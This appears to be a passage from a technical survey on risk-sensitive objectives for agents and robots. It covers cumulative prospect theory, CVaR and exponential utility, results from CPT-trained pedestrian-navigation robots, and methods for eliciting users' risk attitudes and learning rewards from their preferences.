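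The policy with the highest CPT value needs no memory, but it may have to randomise. Suppose an agent can choose between a 50% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. Both have a CPT value of about 3.2, but choosing between them with a fair coin has a value of 4.1. The coin toss gives the agent a 0.5% chance of winning 100, which the weighting curve raises to 3.7%. It also lowers the mean from 5 to 3 compared with always taking the 50% chance. An agent that maximises CPT value accepts the lower mean because it copies the human error of overweighting small probabilities.

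Jared Markowitz (not the Markowitz of portfolio theory), Chau and Wang (2021) applied CPT to neural networks in *Deep CPT-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to cross a space with ten moving pedestrians who could not see it. The robot earned up to 1 for progress towards its goal and lost 0.02 at every step. A collision ended the run but had no other penalty. They first trained the network for the mean as usual, then retrained only its last layer, separately for the mean, CPT value and CVaR at α = 0.25. They tested each version in 5,000 runs with ten pedestrians and 5,000 with 11 to 15.

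| Pedestrians | Objective | Mean reward | 1st percentile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mean | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| 10 | CPT value | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |
| 10 | CVaR | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| 11–15 | Mean | 0.358 | −0.066 | 18.8% |
| 11–15 | CPT value | 0.375 | −0.123 | 24.0% |
| 11–15 | CVaR | 0.239 | −0.020 | 1.8% |

The CPT robot moved a little more slowly and reached the goal more often than the robot trained to maximize mean reward. It also earned a higher mean reward, so the mean-trained robot had not learned the best policy for its own objective. The comparison therefore reflects the training as well as the objectives. With more pedestrians, the CPT robot had a worse 1st percentile than the mean-trained robot.

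The CVaR robot had the best 1st percentile but almost never reached its goal. Its results are weak evidence about CVaR as a safety measure, because the reward did not penalise collisions directly. The CPT robot relied on a reference point that Markowitz and colleagues designed for the task. This reference point fell from 0.5 to 0.2 as the robot made progress, so that the robot would not get credit for saving time by colliding early.

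### Inferring an attitude to risk

A designer can ask the user about risk instead of using typical parameters. A common method is the multiple price list, a table of choices in which an amount changes from row to row. The row at which a person switches from a gamble to a sure amount shows roughly what the gamble is worth to them. *I Choose For You* (2026) used steps of \$1 in its questions about risk. To encourage honest answers, it selected a fifth of the participants and paid each according to one of their choices.

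How someone values a single gamble can set an objective's parameter, but it doesn't show which objective is right. Suppose someone values a coin toss for \$20 or nothing at \$8.50. This fits exponential utility with β = 0.03, CVaR with α = 0.87, or a linear value scale with a weight of 0.425 on the 50% chance. If the running example is also in dollars, then with these parameters, exponential utility recommends the protected plan and CVaR recommends the unprotected one.

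More questions of the same kind may not show whether a person has a curved value scale or weights probabilities. Suppose a person values a chance $p$ of winning 100 at $100p^2$, for every $p$. The person may have the curved scale $\sqrt{x/100}$ and treat probabilities correctly, or may have a linear scale and give a chance $p$ the weight $p^2$. A coin toss between 25 and 100 distinguishes the two, because a person with the curved scale would value it at 56.25 and one who weights probabilities would value it at 43.75. The difference matters to a planner because only the curved scale satisfies independence.

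Caution can also come from beliefs. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* modelled how mice explore, but the data did not show whether cautious mice were maximising nested CVaR or simply expected more danger. A person's risk aversion can also change with the setting. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants' risk aversion changed depending on whether gambles added to their wealth or multiplied it. For every participant, it was closer to what makes wealth grow fastest over time than to any fixed utility function. A designer who measures risk aversion with gambles for fixed sums may therefore get the wrong value for gambles that multiply wealth.

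Most methods for learning a robot's reward function from people's preferences assume that people maximise expected utility. If a user weights a 1% chance of a collision as 4%, such a method will overestimate how bad the user thinks a collision is by a factor of four. The robot will then be too cautious when the chance of a collision is 50%, which the same user weights as only 45%.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. For each of seven actions, they simulated 50 outcomes and recorded features such as progress, distance from pedestrians and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions by either expected utility or CPT. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the CPT parameters together with the reward.

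When users followed CPT, the CPT learner chose better actions and improved steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's errors remained larger. When users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people for later work. They scored each action by the user's own valuation, including its distortions, but a learner that separates the reward from the attitude to risk also lets a designer keep the user's reward and correct their attitude to risk.

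Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Their method keeps track of all the value and weighting curves that fit the answers so far, then looks for a question that cuts this set through its centre, so that either answer rules out a large part of it. It uses four kinds of question:

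- a sure loss, or a chance of the largest loss and otherwise nothing
- a sure gain, or a chance of the largest gain and otherwise nothing
- nothing for certain, or a gamble between the largest gain and the largest loss
- a sure amount, or a gamble between some gain and some loss

Answers to the questions about the largest gain and loss show how much more one matters than the other. The method starts with even odds and halves the range of possible probabilities after each answer. In the example, ten questions gave a ratio of 1.019, and the true value was 1.023.

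Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person whose curves they knew. With 50 questions of each of the other three kinds, or about 160 questions in all, the estimated curves correctly predicted 98% of new choices. That is a lot of questions to ask a real user, whose answers would also be less consistent. Some of the new choices may have been easy to predict. If Zhang and colleagues drew the three amounts in each test question independently, the sure amount was outside the gamble's range about two thirds of the time, and anyone who prefers more money to less would answer those questions the same way.

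The questions about only gains or only losses compare a sure amount with a chance of one fixed prize, so they have the same weakness as the $100p^2$ example. The method therefore needs assumptions about the shape of the curves to separate the value scale from the weighting. Where several pairs of curves still fit the answers, Zhang and colleagues use the pair that gives the highest risk, so a user who answers fewer questions gets a more cautious assessment.
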